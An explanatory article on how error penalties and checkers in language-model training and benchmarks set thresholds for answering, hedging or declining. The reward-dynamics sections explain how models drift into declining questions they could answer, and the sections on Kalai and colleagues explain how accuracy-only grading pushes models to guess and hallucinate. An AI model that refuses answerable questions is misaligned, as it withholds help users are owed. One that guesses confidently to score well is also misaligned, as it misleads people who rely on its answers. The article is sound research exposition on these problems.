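# Penalties for failed verification, and when they make AI models decline or hedge too much

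## Answers, checks and the option to decline

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One remedy is to require the model to support its answer with a source. A person or a program then checks the support and scores the answer. An answer gains a point if it passes and loses points if it fails, while declining to answer usually scores somewhere in between. The penalty for failed verification is the number of points lost when an answer fails. Its size affects how much a model says as well as how accurate it is, because a model can avoid losing points by saying less or by being right more often.

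Take an invented case. A user asks an assistant when a certain bridge opened. The assistant can search a collection of documents, and it must attach a word-for-word quotation that supports the date. A checker then accepts or rejects the answer together with its quotation. The checker may be a program that compares the date with a stored reference answer, a second language model that reads the quotation, or a person. The bridge opened in June 1932, a year later than planned. Four things can happen:

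| Outcome | What the assistant returns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | "1932", with a line from a county history that gives the opening date | 1 |
| Refuted | "1930", with a line about the start of work on the piers; the checker's reference answer is 1932 | −3 |
| Not confirmed | "1932", with a line about how much time the bridge saved on the way to market | −3 |
| Declined | "I don't know" | 0 |

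Refuted and unconfirmed answers both count as failed verification, so the four outcomes have only three different rewards. L is the size of the penalty, which is 3 here. A three-way reward is a training reward with separate values for correct, declined and wrong answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse this kind of table for any size of penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adjusts the reward for "I don't know" instead, which also changes the balance between answering and declining.

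### One table, two models

Let p be the probability that the checker accepts the assistant's answer. Answering then earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. Declining earns 0 points, so answering scores better on average only when p is above 3/4. For a penalty of L points, the threshold is t = L/(1 + L).

Now give two models the same 100 questions. Model A has a 95% chance of passing on 90 of them and a 45% chance on the other ten. Model B has a 95% chance on 30 questions and a 15% chance on the other 70. Their average totals under the table are these:

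| Policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | −144 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the 95% questions | 72 | 24 |

Both models would score highest by answering selectively, but that requires a model to tell its strong questions from its weak ones. A model that can't do this has to either answer everything or decline everything. Under the same penalty, model A scores higher by answering everything, so the penalty doesn't stop it from guessing on its ten weak questions, including the bridge question if it is one of them, even though each of those attempts loses 1.2 points on average. Model B scores higher by declining everything, including 30 questions that it would almost always get right.

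Training can push a model towards a blanket policy even when it has some ability to tell the questions apart. The same weights produce its response to every question, so an adjustment that makes declining more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, a model drifts into declining everything only if answering everything loses points on average, as it does for model B, and the questions share part of the machinery that decides whether to answer. If each question had its own separate setting, losses on the questions a model answers badly could not make it decline the ones it answers well.

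### A wrong claim and a true claim with failed support

In training, the model receives the same −3 for "1930" as for the badly supported "1932", but the two answers need different corrections. "1930" is the wrong year, so the model should change it or withhold it. "1932" is right but came with a useless quotation, so the model should keep the year and find a better quotation. If the right document is missing from the collection, or the checker cannot open it, the model may have nothing to correct.

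Human checkers also give the same mark to false answers and to answers without enough evidence. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters to mark an answer "not supported" if they knew it to be false or if they needed "any extra information to be convinced".

Programs can reject true answers for more trivial reasons. Under exact match, a common rule for short answers, the checker gives 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word, ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. If the only reference is "1932", then "June 1932" scores 0, although it is true and more informative. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compare exact match with token-F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.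 Under token-F1, "June 1932" scores two thirds, the harmonic mean of one half (the share of its words that are in the reference) and one (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer).

Checkers also accept some wrong answers. Suppose the assistant answers "1931" and quotes a 1930 newspaper report that the bridge "will open in June 1931", but the bridge did not open that year. A checker that sees only the quotation may well accept the answer, because the quotation supports it. So p in the calculation above is strictly the chance of passing the check. It equals the chance of being correct only when the checker accepts every correct answer and no others.

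### Declining and hedging

Declining means giving no answer. Hedging means giving an answer with added doubt or making a weaker claim, so that less of it can turn out wrong. "The bridge opened in the early 1930s" and "possibly 1932, though I am not certain" are both hedges. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, places replies on a scale from 0, a plain answer, to 1, a full refusal, and calls the values in between partial abstention.

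The distinction between declining and hedging matters for scoring because the reward table has a row for declining but none for hedging. The best-scoring behaviour therefore depends on how the checker classifies a hedge, even when the penalty stays the same. Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of naming the right year and a 95% chance of being right about "the early 1930s". If the checker accepts the vaguer answer as correct, hedging raises the expected score from −0.6 to 0.8, which also beats the 0 for declining. If the checker insists on a year, the vague answer loses 3 points. If the checker treats it as a refusal, it scores 0.

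An assistant should hedge when the evidence is uncertain, for example by telling the user that the documents disagree about the year. In the Model Spec, which describes how its assistants should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to state uncertainty where needed, but warns against "excessive qualifications" on questions where there is no valid opposing view. If an assistant has a 95% chance of being right that the year is 1932 but writes "the early 1930s", it withholds the answer the user asked for.

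### Coverage, accuracy and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are correct. Neither figure is very informative without the other. A model that answers only one easy question in a hundred, and gets it right, has perfect accuracy on answered questions but a coverage of 1%.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about bridges and gets 70 right. Its coverage is 100%, its accuracy is 70%, and under the table's scoring it earns 70 − 90 = −20 points. A more cautious version declines 40 of the questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right. Its coverage falls to 60%, its accuracy on answered questions rises to 90%, and it earns 54 − 18 = 36 points, but users receive 16 fewer correct answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026)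 describes the usual method, in which the system computes an uncertainty score for each question and declines when the score exceeds a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff reduces coverage and can reduce the error rate among the questions it still answers.

Over-abstention means declining questions on which the probability of being correct is above the threshold, which is three quarters in this example. Many evaluations measure something slightly different. For example, one measure that Wen and colleagues collect is the share of questions that the model declined although human labels marked them as ones to answer. Those labels don't depend on the penalty or on the particular model's chance of being correct. Under a penalty of 3, an assistant with a 60% chance of answering the bridge question correctly is right to decline, but this measure would count the refusal against it.

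A model that uses its own confidence to decide whether to answer needs that confidence to be accurate. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is correct. If an assistant gives 100 dates with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident. It answers because the expected gain in the table at 80% is 0.2 points, but it actually loses an average of 0.8 points per question. An underconfident assistant might report 60% confidence on questions it would get right 85% of the time. It then declines to answer and misses an average gain of 0.4 points per question.

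Good calibration does not guarantee useful choices. An assistant that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it can't use that confidence to pick out the questions worth answering. With L = 3, it would decline them all.

### Learning from the checker's reward

Developers can use the table to train the assistant as well as grade it, through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the checker's verdict is converted to a number, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with higher numbers more likely. When a fixed rule can compute the number from the answer, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such rules for mathematics and programming. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box. For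 programming, the rules used a compiler and a set of test cases to check the answer.

Many of the experiments on penalties use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the training program samples a group of answers from the model and gives each answer a score called its advantage. To calculate it, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

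Suppose the program samples four replies to the bridge question: one accepted, one refuted and two declined. Their rewards are 1, −3, 0 and 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are 1.00 for the accepted reply, −1.67 for the refuted one and 0.33 for each refusal. The update encourages the refusals even though their reward is 0, because the refuted answer pulled the average below zero. In GRPO, whether a refusal is encouraged therefore depends on the rewards of the other replies in its group. If the other three replies had all been accepted, a refusal would have had the lowest reward, and the update would have discouraged it.

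The group also provides a rough estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. *TIAR* (2026) counts the correct, wrong and abstaining samples separately and computes the success rate among the attempts alone. Here that rate is one in two, well below the three quarters needed to justify answering when the penalty is 3, although two attempts are too few for a reliable estimate.

When every reply in a group receives the same reward, each reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero. Jayadas and colleagues point out that such a group contributes nothing to the update, no matter how many of its answers were wrong. This applies to a group of four accepted answers as well as to a group of four refusals. *KARL* (2026) says this is why learning stops once a model declines everything, because a group with no attempts provides no reward signal that an attempt might have succeeded.

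This happens less often in larger groups. Jayadas and colleagues sample five answers per question, *DeepSeek-R1* samples 16 and *DeepSeekMath* samples 64. If a model declines the bridge question 95% of the time, all the samples will be refusals in about 77% of groups of five, 44% of groups of 16 and 4% of groups of 64.

Most such training also includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The training program compares the current model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training, and subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the quantity it maximizes. Menick and colleagues added a KL penalty to stop their model from collapsing onto a single high-reward output. "I don't know" could easily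 become such an output when wrong answers are heavily penalized.

The term's weight determines how strongly it keeps the model close to the reference model. If the reference model answers the bridge question 90% of the time, and only the choice between answering and declining is counted, a model that has drifted to answering it 50% of the time has a divergence of about 0.51. The divergence rises to about 1.76 if the model answers only 10% of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* and Jayadas and colleagues both use a weight of 0.001, so the program subtracts less than 0.002 even at a divergence of 1.76, while the advantages in the group of four ran from −1.67 to 1. *DeepSeekMath* uses a weight of 0.04, which would raise the amount subtracted to about 0.07.

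The reference model can also change during training, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the latest version of the model replaced it every 400 steps. If the new reference has already drifted towards declining, the KL term then resists a return to answering.

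## How the penalty sets a confidence threshold

With a penalty of 3, the assistant in the bridge example does better by answering only if its chance of passing the check is above three quarters. The same comparison works for any three rewards. Let C be the reward for an accepted answer, D the reward for declining and W the reward for a failed answer, with C above W. If the checker accepts the answer with probability p, answering earns pC + (1 − p)W on average, while declining earns D. Answering therefore pays more when

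p > (D − W) / (C − W).

The right-hand side measures how far D lies along the range from W to C. If declining scores no better than a wrong answer, the threshold is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making. If declining scores as much as a correct answer, the threshold is 1 and any risk of error makes declining the better choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that OpenAI's Model Spec only ranks the outcomes, placing a correct answer above declining and declining above a wrong answer. That ranking puts the threshold between 0 and 1 but doesn't determine its exact value.

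With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer, the formula becomes t = L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The penalty for a chosen threshold is L = t/(1 − t), the odds of being correct at that threshold. At 0.75, an assistant gives three correct answers for every wrong one, so the three points it gains equal the three it loses. The penalty rises steeply near certainty, from 9 at a threshold of 0.9 to 99 at 0.99.

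Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing this rule into test instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for mistakes, where t is the confidence threshold. They pair a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.

### Chow's rule

The rule is much older than language models. It comes from work on machines that recognise printed characters and can "reject" a character by leaving it unclassified. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, which correspond to W, D and C. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the optimum rejection rule and derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.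 Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule compactly. The machine finds the most probable class and rejects the case if that class's probability is below a threshold that depends on the relative penalties for error and rejection.

Later papers often use losses instead of rewards. A correct classification has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, so the confidence threshold is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, where the system should give a classification only if its confidence is above 0.8. A penalty of 4 sets the same threshold for a language model.

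### Penalising errors or paying for abstention

A developer can also set the threshold by scoring wrong answers at 0 and giving partial credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues call a penalty of L "strategically equivalent" to a credit of L/(1 + L) for declining. If the credit is t, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts the credit to a penalty. With t = 0.75, the scores for correct, declined and wrong answers change from 1, 0.75 and 0 to 1, 0 and −3.

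Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a different scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t and declining earns 0. The expected reward for answering is then simply p − t. Here are four ways to write a threshold of 0.75:

| Scale | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
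| Credit for declining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Costs, written as negative rewards | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

In every row, the reward for declining is three quarters of the way from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a correct one. Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change that proportion. A policy that scores best on one scale therefore scores best on all of them.

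The choice of scale can still matter for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues used credit for declining in their tests because they thought its incentives were easier to understand, although a small comparison with error penalties suggested similar performance. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also uses the credit scale in its prompts. The scale makes no difference in GRPO training, because GRPO calculates each advantage relative to the average and spread of its group. The four replies to the bridge question would earn 1, 0, 0.75 and 0.75 on the credit scale, and their advantages would still be 1.00, −1.67, 0.33 and 0.33.

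Averages over several thresholds depend on the scale. On the penalty scale, a wrong answer loses 1 point at L = 1 and 9 points at L = 9, so results at the strictest setting can dominate the average. The credit scale keeps every score between 0 and 1. Changing the scale could therefore reverse the ranking of two models by average score, even if their answers stay the same.

### Five questions and the break-even penalty

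Suppose an assistant faces five questions and L = 3. Each answer earns 4p − 3 points on average:

| Chance of passing | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for answering | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.2 |

Answering only the 0.95 and 0.8 questions earns 1.0. Answering all five loses 3.2. Adding the 0.6 question to the two good ones lowers the score to 0.4, which is still better than declining everything. A positive total therefore doesn't prove that every answer was worth giving. Terven and colleagues give a formula that explains why. On their scale, the average score equals coverage multiplied by the difference between accuracy on answered questions and the threshold. The three answers have an average accuracy of 78%, which is above the threshold, so the total stays positive even though the weakest one loses 0.6 points.

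The next table shows how the best selective policy for the same five questions changes with the penalty. The counts of correct and wrong answers are averages.

| L | Threshold | Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Score | Score for answering all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.95 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.35 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | −3.2 |
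| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −15.5 |

As the penalty rises, users lose more correct answers for each error avoided. Raising L from 1 to 3 removes 0.4 wrong answers and 0.6 correct ones, or 1.5 correct answers per error avoided. Raising it from 3 to 9 removes 0.2 wrong answers and 0.8 correct ones, or four correct answers per error avoided.

The break-even penalty is the one at which answering everything scores the same as declining everything. If average accuracy is p and the penalty is L, answering everything scores an average of p − L(1 − p) per question, which is zero when L = p/(1 − p). The five questions have an average accuracy of 0.59, so their break-even penalty is 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44. Above that penalty, an assistant that can't tell which questions it is more likely to get right should decline them all.

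The break-even penalty depends only on the average chance of passing. It would be the same for five questions that each had a 59% chance, but selecting among them would gain nothing. With the original five, an assistant that can tell them apart earns 1.41 points at the break-even penalty by answering the best three, while answering all five or declining all five earns 0.

Real models can have quite low break-even penalties. Kalai and colleagues tested four of them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions told the models never to abstain, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.46. A model that answered everything at those rates would break even at penalties of about 2.4 and 0.85. When the instructions stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, scored below zero on average, so they would have done better by declining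 every question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but their negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers they still gave were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

A developer who can't put a number on the penalty for errors can set a target instead. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove that setting either a maximum error rate among the answers given or a minimum coverage leads to the same kind of strategy as setting a penalty. The system answers when its chance of error is below a cutoff, declines when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the cutoff.

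Suppose the developer of the five-question assistant allows an error rate of 10%. Answering only the 0.95 question gives an expected error rate of 5%, and always answering the 0.8 question too raises it to 12.5%. The assistant reaches exactly 10% by always answering the 0.95 question and answering the 0.8 question half the time. Its cutoff is then a 0.8 chance of being correct, which is the same threshold that a penalty of 4 sets.

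### The penalty in multiple-choice exams

Some exams choose the penalty so that a blind guess is worth nothing on average. With k options, a blind guess has a 1/k chance of being right, and the break-even formula gives

L = (1/k) / (1 − 1/k) = 1/(k − 1).

The penalty for a wrong answer is then a quarter of a point with five options, a third of a point with four, and a whole point on a true-or-false question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists several exams that penalise wrong answers or, equivalently, give partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests.

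This penalty sets the threshold at 1/k, which is too low to give a well-calibrated student any reason to leave a blank. The probabilities of the k options add up to 1, so the most likely option always has a probability of at least 1/k. (For the same reason, Hellman and Raviv consider only thresholds of one half or more when there are two classes.) A student who rules out one of four options and guesses among the rest has a one-in-three chance of being right, and gains a ninth of a point on average. Blind guessing gains nothing on average under the exam formula, but a student with any useful knowledge should still guess. To make students decline when they are less than 75% confident on a four-option question, the examiner would need a penalty of 3, which is nine times as large.

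The formula helps even less with questions that have no list of options. A blind guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so a penalty of 1/364, which is hardly different from no penalty, would cancel the expected gain. For open questions, a developer has to base the penalty on the harm that a wrong answer does.

### What misjudged confidence costs

All these thresholds assume the assistant's estimate of its chance of passing is accurate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto stress in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the system's probabilities are exact. If its estimates are too high, it accepts cases it should reject, and if they are too low, it rejects too many.

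A wrong estimate does no harm, however, unless it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. (Proper scoring rules, by contrast, reward a model for getting the number itself right.) When an estimate does cross the threshold, the average loss on that question is 1 + L times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Some examples:

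| True chance of passing | Assistant's estimate | Cost at L = 3 | Cost at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | none | declines, misses 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | declines, misses 0.8 | declines, misses 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | none | answers, loses 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | answers, loses 0.6 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | answers, loses 0.6 | answers, loses 3.0 |

Underconfidence can lose the assistant at most 1 point per question, because a correct answer earns only 1 point, while overconfidence can lose it up to L points. Raising L from 3 to 9 therefore triples the largest possible loss from overconfidence but doesn't change the largest possible loss from underconfidence. It also makes slight underconfidence matter on the questions the assistant is most likely to get right. If the assistant has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly but estimates it at 0.85, it still answers at L = 3 but declines at L =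 9.

Changing the penalty can't always compensate for bad confidence estimates. Suppose an assistant has an 85% chance of getting dates right but estimates 70%, and a 60% chance of getting names right but estimates 80%. At L = 3 it declines to give dates and answers with names, the reverse of what it should do. Any threshold low enough for it to give dates also lets it give names.

Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class. They tested this with two classifiers that labelled pixels in combined optical and radar images of farmland as one of five kinds of ground, such as potatoes or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the test pixels, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

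Better estimates of whether an answer is correct can raise coverage and reduce errors without changing the penalty. Terven and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which answers from the open model Qwen3-14B to release: the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, adjusted for calibration, and a separately trained selector. Across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 trivia questions, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions not used for training or calibration, the selector scored higher than the model's own judgement but lower than declining every question would have.

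### Four causes of declining too much

Suppose a wrong answer harms users three times as much as a correct answer helps them, and an assistant declines a question it has an 80% chance of answering correctly. With a penalty of L = 3, answering would have gained 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should have answered. It could have declined for any of four reasons.

The developer may have trained the assistant with too large a penalty. At L = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so the assistant maximizes its expected reward by declining whenever its confidence is lower than that. It declines too often only relative to the harm its errors would do to users, and more training under the same reward would make it decline more reliably. A single penalty for all questions makes this mistake likely, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym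 with a false claim about how much weight a lift can carry.

The assistant may be underconfident. If it estimates its chance of being correct at 70%, it declines even though the penalty is right. Lowering the penalty to 2 would reduce the threshold to two thirds, so the assistant would answer this question, but it would also answer others on which its true chance of being correct is too low for users. Correcting the confidence estimate avoids that side effect.

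The checker may reject correct answers, as an exact-match program does when a valid answer is missing from its list. If it rejects one correct answer in ten and accepts no incorrect ones, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct has a 72% chance of passing, just below the threshold.

Finally, training may fail to find the best policy even when the reward, the checker and the assistant's confidence are all sound. In the five-question pool at L = 3, an assistant that shifts all its decisions together can raise its score from −3.2 to 0 by declining everything, without reaching the 1.0 it would score by answering selectively. Che and colleagues analyse this drift, which occurs in this pool only when the penalty is above the break-even figure of 1.44. Training can also fail to help at all. Terven and colleagues ran twelve reinforcement learning experiments on Qwen3-14B, changing how they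 grouped the samples, how they varied the stated thresholds and whether the reward followed those thresholds. None of these changes produced a consistent gain, although each run used only 504 questions.

A developer can distinguish the causes by making the assistant answer a large batch of the questions it declined and asking people to judge the answers. Suppose people find 80% of them correct. If the checker accepts only 72%, it is rejecting correct answers. If the checker also accepts 80% but the assistant's average estimate of its chance of being correct is 70%, the assistant is underconfident. If all three figures are 80%, the developer should look at the penalty used in training. At L = 9, declining earned more reward on average than answering, so the assistant did what it was trained to do. At L = 3, answering earned more, so training failed to teach the assistant to answer. Underconfidence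 about dates can cancel out overconfidence about names in these averages, so the developer should repeat the comparison within each topic.

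## The argument that accuracy grading rewards guessing

With no penalty for errors, the confidence threshold is 0, and an assistant gains by naming a year for the bridge even if it has almost no idea which is right. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint that most tests of language models work this way, and that this helps explain why models still hallucinate. A later version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

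The preprint opens with an example in which the researchers asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper attributes the persistence of such answers to how models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give a declined question the same zero as a wrong answer, so some guess always has a higher expected score than declining. Developers favour models that score well on benchmarks, so the models they release tend to guess. The claim about expected scores is a theorem, and anyone can check the claim about benchmarks by reading their scoring rules, but the claim about developers is harder to establish.

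The argument starts with the errors a model makes after pretraining, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the text contains none. They relate generating text to a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones in an equal mix of the two. If the model's own probabilities would misclassify a share m of that mix, its error rate when it generates text is at least 2m − r − δ. Here r is the ratio of valid answers to possible wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong. A model that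 always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly. Developers therefore have to use post-training, the stage that turns a text imitator into an assistant, to teach the model when to decline.

### Why declining never scores best

Suppose a grader gives every response 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for declining. The model is given this rule but not the accepted answers, so it can only assign each answer a probability of being accepted. Observation 1 in the preprint is that declining never has the highest expected score, whatever those probabilities are.

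The proof assumes that the list of possible answers is finite and that the grader accepts at least one of them. The answers' probabilities of acceptance therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Its expected score equals that probability, which is higher than the 0 that declining always earns.

The proof shows that accuracy grading rewards guessing, but not by how much. A blind guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing on 1,000 such questions gains fewer than three points. A model with a 40% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions about bridges gains 400 points on average by answering them all. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would lose 1,400. Accuracy grading therefore encourages answers based on partial knowledge much more strongly than it encourages blind guesses.

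Kalai and colleagues point out that the result also holds for models that can search for evidence. If an assistant searches its documents for the bridge's opening date and finds nothing useful, accuracy grading still favours guessing a year.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for declining to answer. Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, each of which combines several tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields.

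The exception is WildBench, where language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Declining may still score worse than making things up. Under the grading instructions, a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, while one that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4. A grader could easily give "I don't know" a 3 or 4.

Four of the ten benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark wrong answers, especially long ones, as correct. This further rewards guessing, because even a wrong guess can earn the point.

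The survey is good evidence about the tests developers cite most, but those tests aren't a random sample. The full HELM collection contains hundreds of tests, and some treat "I don't know" as the correct answer. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of an explosion, and the question is who probably planted the bomb.

Declining also matters less on some of the ten benchmarks than on others. IFEval tests whether a model can write text that follows instructions, such as using no commas. A failed attempt is unlikely to mislead anyone the way a wrong answer to a factual question can.

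### Two models on SimpleQA

In a summary of the preprint on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. The figures come from the system card for GPT-5, the document that reports the model's test results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

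The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of L points per error, o4-mini earns 24 − 75L points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini earns 22 − 26L, so a penalty above about 0.04 is enough to put the newer model ahead. At L = 1 they score −51 and −4, both below the 0 they would have earned by declining every question.

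The two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they guess. The comparison shows that an accuracy score can hide a large difference in errors, but it doesn't show how either model's score would change if it guessed more or less often.

### Do leaderboards cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues cite the results that companies publish with new models as evidence that developers care about these benchmarks. Google reported scores on SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, among other tests, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same benchmarks. These results show that developers advertise accuracy scores, but not whether a company used those scores to choose between versions of a model, or whether the version it chose guessed more than the others.

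A direct test would be to train several versions of one pretrained model, select one by accuracy and another by a score that penalises errors, and compare how often the two guess. The preprint contains no such experiment. In the summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues also make a weaker claim than the argument might suggest. They write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing by how they measure performance.

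OpenAI's own SimpleQA example fits poorly with a strong version of the claim. Accuracy leaderboards didn't stop the company from releasing GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declined half the questions on this test and was slightly less accurate than o4-mini. They may still have limited how much declining OpenAI would accept. SimpleQA also isn't one of the ten benchmarks in the survey, so the company may have given up little on the scores it most wanted to advertise.

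Post-training could also encourage guessing independently of leaderboards. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The charts don't show which part of the reinforcement learning caused the change. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on new information can lower its hallucination rate at first but raise it later.

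A training reward can have the same flaw as a benchmark. In the earlier GRPO example, one of the four replies to the bridge question was accepted, one was refuted and two were refusals. At L = 3, the update encouraged the refusals. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the accepted reply an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update then discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages the wrong year. A developer who trains with this reward will push the model towards guessing, even without pressure to do well on a leaderboard.

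### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination test would not solve the problem, because hundreds of accuracy tests would still reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state how they score errors and abstentions. A test question that does this is called an open rubric, and the instructions described earlier, which give a confidence threshold and the matching penalty, are one example. At a threshold of 0, the question works like an ordinary accuracy test, and the instructions can ask for a best guess.

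Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but mostly left the penalty out of the instructions. Developers then have to guess the penalty's size, and a model that suits a small penalty will do badly under a large one. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty size by adjusting its answers. Kalai and colleagues think stated penalties would also make it easier for developers to agree on a test, even if the exact thresholds are arbitrary or random.

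"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the term behavioural calibration for a model's ability to answer when its chance of being correct is above a stated threshold and decline when it is below. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics in the *Nature* article's case study, the SimpleQA test of four late-2025 models described earlier. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and published a notebook with code for repeating the tests. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notebook sends the questions to the four models with different instructions about abstaining and grades the replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt.

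The case study also tested a consistency check meant to reduce hallucinations. The check compares two sampled answers to the same question, since disagreement suggests that the model is unsure. When the instructions didn't state a rubric, adding the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions did state the rubric, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73. One plausible reason is that a model told that errors carry no penalty can still give its best guess when its samples disagree.

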